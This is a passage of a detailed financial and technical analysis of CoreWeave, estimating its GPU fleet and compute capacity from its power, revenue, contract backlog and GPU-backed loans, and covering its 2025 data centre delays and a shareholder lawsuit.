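The dollar value of CoreWeave's equipment is more useful for tracking growth than for counting GPUs. To estimate the number of chips from it, a reader would need to know what CoreWeave paid for each one and how much of the total is networking and other equipment. The value also falls as the equipment ages, even if every chip is still running.

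Estimating chip numbers from capital spending has a further problem, because spending can far exceed the value of the equipment brought into operation in the same period. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's capital spending was $14.5 billion, or about $72 million for each megawatt it switched on. For 2026 as a whole, EconoTimes reports planned spending of $37 billion to $39 billion and an expected increase of about 1 GW in active power, or around $38 million per megawatt. An estimate of new chips based on the third quarter's spending would be nearly twice as high as one based on the annual rate, partly because CoreWeave had taken some deliveries early.

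#### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI compares fleets with different chips by measuring their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same speed on paper. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had 384,000 H100-equivalents on 0.6 GW at the end of 2024. At the same ratio, CoreWeave's 360 MW would support about 230,000. That is close to the 250,000 GPUs CoreWeave reported, especially since some of those were older and slower than an H100.

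Epoch AI had to infer how many chips OpenAI had from OpenAI's power and Nvidia's sales. CoreWeave's prospectus provided a way to test estimates based on power, because it was a rare case where a company had published both its power and its number of GPUs. The 10-K passage doesn't allow the same test for 2025, when the mix of chips was changing quickly and a test would have been more valuable.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Scaling this to CoreWeave's 850 MW gives about 780,000, with a range of roughly 560,000 to 980,000. A fleet of 500,000 GPUs with three Hopper chips for every two Blackwell chips comes to about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Both calculations use the same figures for how much power each chip needs, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

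Epoch AI also estimates OpenAI's compute from reported spending on cloud computing. This method gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, only 6% below the estimate from power. But for the end of 2024 it gives 506,000, about a third above the estimate from power. An error of about a third would not be surprising for CoreWeave either.

The two fleets also overlap, since OpenAI rents some of its chips from CoreWeave. Adding the two estimates together would count those chips twice.

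Counting CoreWeave's chips from chip makers' sales is harder. Epoch AI also estimates how many AI chips the largest companies own by dividing up those sales. It puts the remainder in a category called "Other", for which it has no comprehensive breakdown. This method works for the very largest owners but gives no separate total for a company in "Other".

Sales data put the worldwide total at over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. CoreWeave's 800,000 or so would be about 5% of that. By September 2026 its fleet had probably grown to around 1.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly seven times its capacity at the end of 2024, even though the number of GPUs had less than quadrupled.

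### What could a fleet this size train?

Developers and regulators often measure the scale of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Some AI laws impose extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The time needed to reach that total depends on the number of chips, their peak speed and how much of that speed the run achieves.

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. (Epoch AI's figure of nearly 2 × 10^15 is for less precise 8-bit arithmetic.) Training runs get much less than the peak because chips wait for data and sometimes fail. In its prospectus, CoreWeave puts typical performance at 35% to 45% of the peak.

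At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. It would take 33 days at 35% utilization and 26 days at 45%.

CoreWeave had more than enough chips for this by the end of 2024, when 100,000 GPUs were at most 40% of its fleet. It could not have done the same at the end of 2022, when it had 17,000 GPUs. Even if all of them had been A100s, which have about a third of an H100's peak speed, the work would have taken around a year and a half.

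But a developer may not be able to use the whole fleet for one model. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so they usually need to be close together or have very fast connections. In 2024 CoreWeave's GPUs were spread over 32 data centres and reserved by different customers, which is why a count by site would be so useful. As an indication of scale, the prospectus describes a single cluster of 32,000 GPUs, which may need about 600 miles of fibre cable and 80,000 connections. A cluster of that many H100s would take about 90 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

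The 42,000 H200s that State of AI lists in one CoreWeave cluster would take about 69 days to train a model at this scale, since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100. So a customer would not need to combine several sites, though it might be able to. In the 10-K, CoreWeave says it built the network between its data centres to support large AI workloads spread across different locations.

None of this shows that a customer has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP on CoreWeave's chips. That would take tens of thousands of GPUs working on the same job for weeks, and the power, revenue and GPU totals would look the same whether or not it happened. A customer might instead have used the chips to run finished models or train many smaller ones. It might also have done only part of a large training run at CoreWeave, in which case even a complete record of CoreWeave's clusters would understate the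 run's total compute.

The prospectus describes one training job, a June 2023 benchmark test of how quickly a system could train a model from scratch. CoreWeave's H100 cluster finished it in eleven minutes. Even 100,000 H100s could do only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, less than a three-thousandth of 10^26.

CoreWeave or its customers probably have the data to identify a large training run. According to the 10-K, CoreWeave's Mission Control software monitors GPUs in real time and keeps an audit history of activity. The company presents these records as a service to customers, who can use them to find faults and check who has accessed their systems.

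## What do the contract backlogs say about future compute?

At the end of September 2026, CoreWeave's customers had committed to pay about $132.5 billion for computing it had yet to provide. Delivering this backlog would take nine years at that quarter's rate of revenue, but the contracts last only about five years on average. To deliver it all, CoreWeave would need roughly 2.8 GW of active power, up from 1.7 GW. The backlog is a poor guide to when the extra chips will start running, though. In late 2025 it kept rising even as several data centres for CoreWeave fell behind schedule, reportedly including a site meant for OpenAI.

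### RPO and revenue backlog

CoreWeave publishes two totals for its contracted revenue. The first, remaining performance obligations (RPO), is a standard accounting figure. In its prospectus, CoreWeave defines it as everything it has committed to deliver under its contracts but has not yet delivered, including anything it has already billed for. The second, revenue backlog, is the company's own measure. In its fourth-quarter 2025 results, CoreWeave (2026) defines it as RPO plus other amounts it estimates it will earn under committed contracts.

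At the end of 2025, CoreWeave's RPO was $60.7 billion and its revenue backlog was $66.8 billion. The $6.1 billion difference, about 9% of the backlog, was revenue that CoreWeave expected from signed contracts but did not count as RPO.

| Date | RPO | Revenue backlog |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $9.9 billion | – |
| December 2024 | $15.1 billion | About $15 billion |
| June 2025 | – | $30.1 billion |
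| September 2025 | $50 billion | $55.6 billion |
| December 2025 | $60.7 billion | $66.8 billion |
| June 2026 | $103.7 billion | $104.2 billion |
| September 2026 | – | $132.5 billion |

The year-end figures come mostly from the prospectus and the 2025 annual report. The June 2025 backlog comes from CoreWeave's second-quarter results (2025), and the September 2025 RPO comes from its third-quarter call (2025). For 2026, the June backlog comes from CoreWeave's *2Q26 Results* (2026), the June RPO from Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* (2026), and the September backlog from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

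CoreWeave used RPO in its prospectus and made backlog its headline figure after the IPO, so a series that runs from $15.1 billion to $132.5 billion combines two measures. They were nearly equal at the beginning of 2025, when backlog was $15 billion according to the shareholder letter. The difference matters more around the end of that year, because RPO grew by 302% in 2025 and backlog by about 340%.

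In the first half of 2026, RPO grew by $43 billion and backlog by $37.4 billion, which almost closed the gap between them. Presumably most of the revenue that CoreWeave had only estimated in December had become firm enough to count as RPO by June. If so, up to $5.6 billion of the RPO growth came from contracts already in the backlog, so backlog is the better measure of new orders.

Backlog shrinks as CoreWeave earns revenue, so the change over a quarter understates what customers have added. In the third quarter of 2026, the backlog rose by $28.3 billion while CoreWeave earned $3.7 billion, so customers added about $32 billion. Most of this was $25 billion in commitments from early in the quarter, which CoreWeave (2026) left out of the June total in its second-quarter results. The September total already includes that $25 billion, so adding it again would count it twice.

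A few very large contracts can change the total substantially. In the 10-K, CoreWeave tells investors to expect RPO to grow "in steps" and to decline in some periods.

### What customers have promised

Most of the backlog comes from take-or-pay contracts, which set a fixed price per GPU per hour. CoreWeave bills customers monthly for everything they have reserved. According to the prospectus, committed contracts accounted for 20% of revenue in 2022, 88% in 2023 and 96% in 2024. The rest came from on-demand customers, who pay by the hour without committing in advance, so the backlog excludes their future spending.

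Customers also pay part of the price up front. At the end of 2022, 2023 and 2024, the average prepayment across CoreWeave's active contracts was 15% to 25% of the total contract value. CoreWeave generally credits this money against the last few months' bills and records it as deferred revenue until then.

Customers seem to have prepaid a smaller share of the contracts they signed in 2025. CoreWeave's deferred revenue doubled that year, from $4.1 billion to $8.2 billion, but its RPO quadrupled, so deferred revenue fell from 27% of RPO to 13%. Some of that fall was likely because RPO shrinks over the life of a contract while the prepayment usually stays untouched until the end, which makes the ratio lower when most contracts are new. But if customers had prepaid the same share as before, the ratio should be at least 15% even if every contract were new.

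Either customers negotiated smaller prepayments or much of the money had not arrived yet. Deferred revenue then fell to $7.5 billion by March 2026, according to CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Payments that had not yet arrived seem to be at least part of the explanation, since Global Data Center Hub reports that CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter of 2026 and expected $9 billion in prepayments.

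#### Longer contracts

The average length of CoreWeave's contracts rose from about four years at the end of 2024 to about five a year later. A longer contract adds to the backlog without adding any chips. If a customer rents 10,000 GPUs for five years instead of four at the same annual price, the contract adds 25% more to the backlog.

As a rough correction, dividing the backlog by the average contract length gives $3.8 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $13.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. By this measure, the backlog grew about 3.5-fold in 2025 instead of 4.4-fold. Both annual figures are probably too low, because CoreWeave had already delivered part of many contracts and the remaining revenue was due over less than the full term. CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 was $5.1 billion, above the $3.8 billion figure, though some of it came from contracts signed during the year.

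#### "Up to" and "subject to"

OpenAI owes the full "up to" amount only if CoreWeave delivers, and the definition of backlog includes the same condition. In CoreWeave's results for June 2025, the footnote applied "subject to the satisfaction of delivery" only to the amounts added to remaining performance obligations (RPO). By the end of the year, the wording was "in each case, subject to", which extends the condition to RPO as well.

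The newer wording is more accurate. Take-or-pay terms protect CoreWeave if a customer leaves its chips idle, but not if CoreWeave has no chips to offer. So for most of the backlog, the main uncertainty over the next year or two is whether CoreWeave can build on time. Customers' ability to pay matters more in the later years.

### From dollars to chips

The prospectus gives neither a typical price per GPU-hour nor a cost per GPU. It does give a figure that depends on both. CoreWeave expected to recover its investment in about 2.5 years, based on the contracts it had at the end of 2024, and it explained the calculation:

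payback period = (cost per GPU − prepayment per GPU) ÷ (profit margin × yearly revenue per GPU)

The cost includes servers, networking and other equipment as well as the chip. The profit margin is based on adjusted EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, such as paying staff in shares. The formula deducts the prepayment from the cost because CoreWeave can spend that money on the equipment. If CoreWeave credits the prepayment at the end of the contract, after the payback period, the formula doesn't count it twice.

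We can estimate the price from the cost. CoreWeave spent $8.7 billion on property and equipment in 2024 and added about 197,000 GPUs, or about $44,000 per GPU. This is approximate because some of the spending went to systems that were not yet running, and CoreWeave had not yet paid for everything it had received. For a fleet of mostly Hopper chips, $45,000 per GPU is a reasonable round figure.

The margin was 64% in 2024. A 20% prepayment on a four-year contract is equal to 0.8 years of revenue. If R is the yearly revenue per GPU, the formula becomes:

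2.5 = ($45,000 − 0.8R) ÷ 0.64R

Multiplying out gives 1.6R = $45,000 − 0.8R, so R is $45,000 ÷ 2.4, or $18,750 a year. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the price is about $2.14 per GPU-hour.

OpenAI's first contract with CoreWeave was for up to $11.9 billion. If the full amount pays for five years of computing at $18,750 per GPU per year, it is enough for about 127,000 GPUs. At $4 per GPU-hour, it is enough for about 68,000. The table below shows how the result changes when we vary one assumption at a time.

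| Assumption | Price per GPU-hour | GPUs for $11.9 billion over five years |
|---|---|---|
| $45,000 per GPU, 20% prepayment, four-year contracts, 64% margin | $2.14 | 127,000 |
| Prepayment of 15% | $2.33 | 116,000 |
| Prepayment of 25%, or contracts of five years | $1.98 | 138,000 |
| Margin of 60%, as in 2025 | $2.23 | 122,000 |
| $60,000 per GPU | $2.85 | 95,000 |
| $84,000 per GPU | $4.00 | 68,000 |

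The contract terms change the estimate of future compute by less than 10% in either direction. The cost of a GPU matters far more. CoreWeave's 2024 spending is weak evidence of what it paid for OpenAI's equipment, because it began installing Blackwell systems at scale in 2025.

CoreWeave's balance sheet suggests an upper limit on its cost per GPU in 2025. The value of its property and equipment rose by $18.6 billion that year after about $2.5 billion of depreciation, so it must have acquired about $21 billion worth. Divided among the estimated 250,000 GPUs it added, that is $84,000 each, which corresponds to a price of $4 an hour. The true cost per GPU was probably well below this, because the $21 billion includes equipment not yet in service.

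#### A check based on power

CoreWeave's revenue per megawatt lets us convert contract dollars into megawatts without knowing the cost of a GPU. Revenue divided by average active power was about $8.9 million per megawatt in 2024, $9.9 million in 2025, and an annualized $9.2 million in the third quarter of 2026. This is surprisingly stable given that CoreWeave moved from Hopper to Blackwell chips over the period, and it suggests that CoreWeave's prices per chip have risen roughly in line with the power each chip needs.

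At $9 million to $10 million per megawatt, OpenAI's $2.4 billion a year would pay for about 240 to 265 MW, enough for 113,000 to 126,000 GB200s. This is close to the result from the payback formula. At $4 an hour each, GB200s would earn nearly $17 million per megawatt a year, far more than CoreWeave has earned in any of these periods.

The power-based estimate may be somewhat high. Some active power goes to chips that are not yet earning money, so a fully used megawatt earns more than the average. Part of the contract may also cover storage, which is priced separately. The OpenAI contract probably covers 90,000 to 130,000 GPUs, though 68,000 is possible.

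All these figures assume the chips run for five years, but the contract ends in October 2030, and most of the capacity was probably not running for most of 2025. If OpenAI had to spend the full amount in four years, CoreWeave would need about 159,000 GPUs at $2.14 an hour. If CoreWeave were simply late delivering the capacity, OpenAI might instead pay less than the maximum.

#### What the whole backlog would buy

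The $132.5 billion backlog comes to $26.5 billion a year if spread over five years. At the same revenue per megawatt, CoreWeave would need 2.65 to 2.95 GW to earn that much. It had more than 1.7 GW active in September 2026, so the backlog implies about 1.1 GW more, enough to power roughly 500,000 GB200s. CoreWeave had already contracted for over 4.6 GW, much more than its existing customer contracts seem to require.

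This estimate is rougher than the one for OpenAI. Contracts that are already running have less than five years left, which would increase the power CoreWeave needs at any one time. Contracts that have not started will spread the revenue over a longer period, which would reduce the power needed. In its shareholder letter, CoreWeave sets a target of more than 8 GW of active power by 2030. That is nearly three times what the September 2026 backlog would support, so the target depends on contracts that customers have not signed yet.

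Recent price rises also mean that a dollar of new backlog buys less computing. In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*). AllInvestView's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock* lists price increases for the A100, H100, H200 and L40 in a single quarter. If the third-quarter increases of about 25% and then 10% applied in full to new long-term contracts, the same money would buy about 27% fewer chips. Older contracts keep their fixed prices, so the backlog now mixes contracts at quite different rates, and CoreWeave's total doesn't separate them.

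### The late data centres of 2025

A delay CoreWeave announced in November 2025 shows that the backlog is a poor guide to timing. CoreWeave had been confident about delivery for most of the year. In May, chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal forecast 2025 revenue of $4.9 billion to $5.1 billion and capital spending of $20 billion to $23 billion. On the same call, chief executive Michael Intrator said CoreWeave had beaten its first-quarter revenue forecast by building faster. CoreWeave later raised its revenue forecast.

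In July CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific, a data centre owner. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave had contracts with Core Scientific for more than 500 MW, well over a third of its contracted power. Intrator said that the purchase would "de-risk our future expansion". Core Scientific ended the deal on 30 October after its shareholders did not approve it.

On 10 November CoreWeave lowered its forecasts and blamed a data centre developer's delays. It now expected revenue of $5.05 billion to $5.15 billion, according to StatementDog's *CoreWeave Inc (CRWV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a Chinese-language summary of the call. Management said CoreWeave would not lose any of the contract value and would record the delayed revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Parameter's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Stock Drops as Third Quarter Beat Can't Offset Weak Outlook* quotes Intrator as saying "the overwhelming majority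 of the delay" should be over within that quarter.

Capital spending changed much more than revenue. Fortune reported that CoreWeave cut its capital spending forecast for the year to between $12 billion and $14 billion, lowering the midpoint by $8.5 billion, or 40%, from May. At $45,000 to $84,000 per GPU, $8.5 billion would buy roughly 100,000 to 190,000 GPUs, though some of it would have paid for other things. Revenue barely moved because a site that opens near the end of the year adds only a few weeks of sales that year. CoreWeave reported $5.13 billion in revenue, slightly more than the top of its May forecast.

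The delays did not show up in the backlog, which CoreWeave said in the same results had almost doubled. This is consistent with the definition, since a late contract is still a commitment unless the customer cancels it. But it means that a chip due in December adds as much to the total as one delayed until the following summer.

#### How much CoreWeave disclosed

Most public information about the cause came from outside CoreWeave's announcement. The day after the call, Intrator told CNBC that the problem was at one data centre. When the presenter challenged this, Intrator conceded that it involved one data centre provider, which could mean several sites. CoreWeave's shares fell 16% that day.

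On 15 December the *Wall Street Journal* identified the provider as Core Scientific. It reported that bad weather had caused a delay of several months at a cluster of data centres in Denton, Texas, intended for OpenAI, and that design changes had delayed other sites. It also reported that Core Scientific had begun warning of the delays nine months before CoreWeave lowered its forecast. If that is right, the first warnings came around February 2025, before CoreWeave published its prospectus. These details come from a summary of the newspaper's report in a shareholder's lawsuit against CoreWeave, Raymond Masaitis's *Class Action Complaint* (2026).

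CoreWeave has since changed how it describes the risk. In the prospectus, it said that its cost of revenue might vary as a percentage of revenue because of economies of scale and efficiency. In the same passage of the 10-K, it adds another reason, the timing of data centre openings, "including due to any delays" at sites it leases or owns. It has also moved towards building more of its own sites, including one in Pennsylvania, which Parameter describes as a way to rely less on outside developers.

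CoreWeave's totals don't clearly show whether the delay ended on schedule. Revenue grew by about $500 million in the first quarter of 2026, after growing by about $200 million the quarter before, which is consistent with late capacity coming into service. But CoreWeave added only about 150 to 200 MW of active power in that quarter, and nearly 500 MW in the next. Some of the delayed sites may have opened in the spring, or the larger increase may have come from other projects. Figures for individual sites would show which.

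#### The shareholder lawsuit

Masaitis filed the lawsuit in federal court in New Jersey on 12 January 2026 against CoreWeave, Intrator, Agrawal and Brannin McBee, the chief development officer. The proposed class action covers investors who bought CoreWeave's securities between 28 March and 15 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Overhyped AI Computing Capacity After IPO, Suit Says* (2026), the central accusation is that CoreWeave promised more data centre capacity than it could deliver. Masaitis also alleges that the company understated the risk of depending on a single supplier.

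The complaint quotes CoreWeave's count of 250,000 GPUs as an example of how the company promoted its scale. But its main allegations concern CoreWeave's ability to meet future demand and whether executives knew about problems they did not disclose.

Masaitis relies on the general ban on securities fraud in Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act rather than on Section 11. This makes the case harder to win, because Section 10(b) requires proof that the defendants knew they were misleading investors or were reckless about it. But a Section 11 claim would probably have been worth nothing, because CoreWeave's shares closed at $69.50 on 16 December, far above the IPO price of $40.

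On 13 March 2026, investors asked the court to appoint lead plaintiffs and lawyers. That is the most recent step listed in *CoreWeave, Inc. (NASDAQ*, a page from Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents investors. The firm describes the case as ongoing. CoreWeave's 10-K also mentions two derivative lawsuits from February 2026, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf.

If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, Masaitis's lawyers could obtain the delivery schedules and the warnings from Core Scientific. These records would show which clusters were late and by how much. The public might still not see them, because courts often let companies keep commercial documents confidential and many of these cases settle before trial.

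## What do the loans reveal?

CoreWeave owed $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026, almost six times as much as at the end of 2024. About $17.6 billion of this was loans each backed by specific GPUs and customer contracts. The terms of these loans show things that revenue figures don't, including roughly when CoreWeave paid for a cluster, how creditworthy its customers are, and in some cases which AI developer the cluster is for. They also show that lenders trust Meta much more than CoreWeave to pay its bills.

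### How a GPU loan works

CoreWeave buys much of its equipment with delayed draw term loans (DDTLs), which it draws in steps as it needs the money. It first signs a customer and creates a subsidiary for the deal. The subsidiary is the legal borrower, owns the GPUs and collects the customer's payments.

Lenders commit a maximum amount, and the subsidiary borrows part of it each time it buys equipment. The loan covers only a share of the cost. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements and finds that this share ranges from 60% to 90%. In the newest of the seven, the limit is 70%, and the parent company, CoreWeave, Inc., has to provide the other 30%.

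Once the cluster is running, the customer's payments go into an account reserved for that deal. Lenders take their interest and repayments first, and the parent gets the rest. Four of the agreements also have a "cash trap", which stops money from reaching the parent after certain events, such as a breach of the customer contract serious enough to allow termination.

Lenders have a claim on the subsidiary's shares and nearly all of its assets. If it defaulted, they could take over the subsidiary, which owns the cluster.

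### The first two loans

CoreWeave signed its first DDTL in July 2023, for up to $2.3 billion. The lead lenders were the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar. According to the debt section of CoreWeave's prospectus, the interest rate was 9.62 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing. Including fees, the loan cost about 15% a year.

Each quarter, the subsidiary has to repay the largest of three amounts on this loan: a fixed instalment, the amount that keeps the debt in line with the cash due from customer contracts, or the amount that keeps it in line with the equipment's falling value. Repaying early would have meant paying much of the future interest anyway. This may be why CoreWeave still owed $1.1 billion on the loan in September 2026, even though its newer loans were much cheaper.

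The second DDTL, signed in May 2024, was for up to $7.6 billion. Its interest rate, which is 6 to 13 points above SOFR, and the share of the equipment cost that CoreWeave can borrow both depend on the credit rating of the customer whose contract the loan finances. Customers without an investment-grade rating, which marks a borrower as relatively safe, can account for at most 35% of the value of the subsidiary's equipment and 35% of its projected contract income.

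From January 2026 the subsidiary also has to meet this test:

contract coverage ratio = projected cash from customer contracts ÷ loan payments due ≥ 1.4

If projected contract income is exactly 1.4 times the loan payments, actual income could fall 29% short of the projection and still cover them. CoreWeave must pass the test separately for customers with an investment-grade rating, customers without one, and one "specified customer" whose name is not in the prospectus.

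### The loans since 2023

| Loan | Signed | Maximum | Final repayment | Interest above SOFR | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | July 2023 | $2.3 billion | March 2028 | 9.62 points | Unnamed |
| DDTL 2.0 | May 2024 | $7.6 billion | Five years after each draw | 6 to 13 points | Unnamed |
| DDTL 3.0 | July 2025 | $2.6 billion | August 2030 | 4 points | OpenAI |
| DDTL 2.1 | September 2025 | $3 billion | Five years after each draw | 4.25 points | Reportedly Microsoft and OpenAI |
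| DDTL 4.0 | March 2026 | $8.5 billion | March 2032 | 2.25 points | Unnamed; reportedly Meta |
| DDTL 5.0 | May 2026 | $3.1 billion | November 2031 | 4.5 points | Unnamed |
| DDTL 5.5 | August 2026 | $2.6 billion | About 2031 | 5.5 points | Unnamed; a mix of AI, finance and technology companies |
| New loan | December 2026 | $4.35 billion | About 2032 | 3 points | Reportedly Meta |

The sizes, dates and interest rates of the first four loans come from the prospectus and CoreWeave's 10-K for 2025. Those for DDTL 4.0 come from CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 31 March, and those for DDTL 5.0 from its *Form 8-K* (2026) of 18 May. The DDTL 5.5 entry relies on a press release from CoreWeave (2026).

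The details of the last loan come from news reports because it is so recent. The main report is 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026), a Chinese-language article that cites people familiar with the deal. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) also links the loan to Meta.

Customers' names are harder to find than the loans' financial terms. DDTL 3.0 is the loan most clearly tied to a named customer. Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that represented the lenders, announced that the loan would pay for equipment to serve OpenAI under a long-term agreement. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, also found OpenAI's name in the credit agreement's section on the cash trap.

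CoreWeave told investors only that its DDTL 4.0 loan would finance "a customer contract". Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) identified the customer as Meta and put the contracts behind the loan at $19 billion or more.

CoreWeave published the credit agreements for DDTL 4.0 and 5.0 without their schedules and with some passages blacked out, including the customers' names. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the percentage schedules that set the repayments are missing from every agreement CoreWeave has filed. Outsiders can see how much CoreWeave has repaid so far, but not how much it has to repay each month.

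### What the loans add to the revenue figures

The amount CoreWeave has drawn on a loan gives some idea of when it paid for the equipment. By the end of 2025 it had drawn $340 million of the $2.6 billion available for OpenAI under DDTL 3.0. Six months later the balance was $2.2 billion. This supports the earlier conclusion, based on revenue, that most of the capacity OpenAI ordered in March 2025 was not running for most of that year. It also fits the reported delays at the Texas site.

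This evidence has two weaknesses. CoreWeave can receive equipment before paying for it, and the 10-K shows its accrued purchases rose from $106 million to $5.2 billion during 2025. Some of OpenAI's equipment may also be under DDTL 2.1, on which CoreWeave owed $2.7 billion at the end of the year.

Interest rates can give clues about who the customers are. DDTL 2.0 had an effective interest rate of about 10% at the end of 2025, when SOFR was around 4%. CoreWeave was therefore paying a margin of roughly 6 points, the minimum in a range that went up to 13. Nearly all the money must have gone towards contracts with highly rated customers. Microsoft, which supplied most of CoreWeave's revenue, is the obvious candidate.

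Repayments are also evidence of how long contracts last. CoreWeave repaid about $2.2 billion of DDTL 2.0 in the first nine months of 2026, or 44% of what it owed at the start of the year. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the coverage test leads to fast repayment when customer contracts end before the loan does. If that explains the 2026 repayments, contracts for some of the clusters behind DDTL 2.0 could come up for renewal well before 2030.

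Reports on CoreWeave's loans sometimes show which customer a site will serve, which its revenue and backlog figures never do. 金融界 reports that the December 2026 loan will buy Nvidia GPUs to fulfil a contract with Meta at a data centre in Dalton, Georgia, which CoreWeave operates with Core Scientific. CoreWeave had said its next delayed-draw term loan would cover more than 90% of the spending, so the total cost is probably no more than about $4.8 billion. At $60,000 to $84,000 per GPU, including networking and other equipment, that would buy about 57,000 to 80,000 GPUs, or fewer if newer chips cost more.

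The debt notes also show that CoreWeave now counts one customer's $230 million deposit as debt. A Magnetar fund paid the deposit in 2024 to get computing for the companies it invests in, but had received none by the end of 2025. Since a contract change in February 2025, either side can end the deal, and the fund would then get back its unused deposit plus a return of 12% a year. Someone who had read only about the original agreement might have counted those companies as users of frontier compute.

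### Why Meta's loans are cheaper

The margin on CoreWeave's DDTLs fell from 9.62 percentage points in 2023 to 4 in July 2025 and 2.25 in March 2026. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted Morningstar analyst Luke Yang as saying that creditors were becoming more comfortable with neoclouds. The lenders also changed. According to CoreWeave, Blackstone and Magnetar led the first DDTL, while Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG led DDTL 3.0, joined by JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and others.

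But CoreWeave's next two loans were more expensive, at 4.5 and 5.5 points. The main difference was probably the customer. Moody's rated DDTL 4.0 investment grade, at A3, and DDTL 5.5 below investment grade, at Ba2. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) attributes part of the gap to DDTL 4.0's stronger contractual backing.

DDTL 4.0 had the lowest interest rate even though its lenders have less protection from CoreWeave. The parent company guarantees the loan only against specified "bad acts". The subsidiary's income also needs to be only 1.15 times its loan payments, compared with 1.35 times for DDTL 5.0 and 5.5. From that minimum, income could fall by 13% before it failed to cover the payments, compared with 26% for the other two loans. Lenders would be unlikely to accept such a thin margin unless they were very confident in the customer.

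Bond yields, the annual returns that investors demand, support the same conclusion. In November 2026, Cape Fear Advisors put the yield on new five-year Meta notes at 5.85% and the expected yield on CoreWeave's next Meta-backed loan at 7% to 7.5%. Some of CoreWeave's unsecured notes yielded 17.9%. Meta's credit probably explains most of the difference between the loan and CoreWeave's notes, but some of it comes from the loan's GPU collateral, which the notes lack.

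An investment-grade rating on a CoreWeave loan is a clue that the customer is a large, established company, even when CoreWeave removes the customer's name. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) describes DDTL 5.0 as the first loan of its type that investors can trade after it closes. Its market price could show whether investors are becoming more or less worried about customers that CoreWeave doesn't name.

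### From $8 billion to $47 billion of debt

| Date | Total debt | Interest expense | Interest as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $7.9 billion | $349 million for the year | 18% |
| December 2025 | $21.4 billion | $1.15 billion for the year | 22% |
| June 2026 | About $35 billion | $640 million for the quarter | 25% |
| September 2026 | $46.9 billion | $846 million for the quarter | 23% |

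The annual figures come from the 10-K, and the interest for June 2026 from Fortune. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, gives the September figures. The June debt total is an estimate that subtracts the roughly $12.1 billion CoreWeave added in the third quarter. (金融界 puts the debt in December at only $42.7 billion, without explaining what it counts.)

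In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's interest was about four times its operating income of $207 million. The table also leaves out data centre leases, so it understates CoreWeave's total obligations. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had agreed to pay $38.5 billion on leases that had not yet started.

DDTLs fell from about 45% of CoreWeave's debt at the end of 2025 to 38% in September 2026. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that CoreWeave's total debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Of this, $8 billion was in DDTLs and $14.5 billion was in notes that the parent company sold without collateral. Much of the rest came from equipment suppliers that let CoreWeave pay later.

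This makes the debt less informative about frontier compute. A DDTL finances equipment for particular customers, but the parent can spend the proceeds of an ordinary bond on almost anything. A loan kept off CoreWeave's balance sheet would be even harder to track. 金融界 reports that CoreWeave is treating the December loan this way. If so, its next debt total could omit more than $4 billion of borrowing for GPUs.

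#### The bond sell-off of autumn 2026

In October 2026, investors became much more worried about CoreWeave's debt. The company had sold $2.75 billion of bonds in April at 9.75% interest. On 14 October they traded at 81 cents on the dollar, yielding more than 15%, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% that day. The annual cost of insuring its debt against default had risen from about 5.5% of the insured amount in June to 8.8%.

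The immediate cause is unclear. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) points to a high inflation figure that pushed up interest rates and to several days of falling prices for AI-related shares. Intrator, the chief executive, told staff in a memo that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology companies and act irrationally. The company said its backlog was more than enough to support its debts.

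That reply answers only part of the concern, because the backlog brings in money over several years and CoreWeave has to make some large payments sooner. During the third quarter, the principal due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11 billion, which is more than 80% of the revenue CoreWeave expected for 2026. A company can usually repay old debt with new debt, but this becomes very expensive at a yield of 15%. Yields on some notes rose to 17.9% by late November, before bond prices partly recovered in early December.

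#### Customers as a source of money

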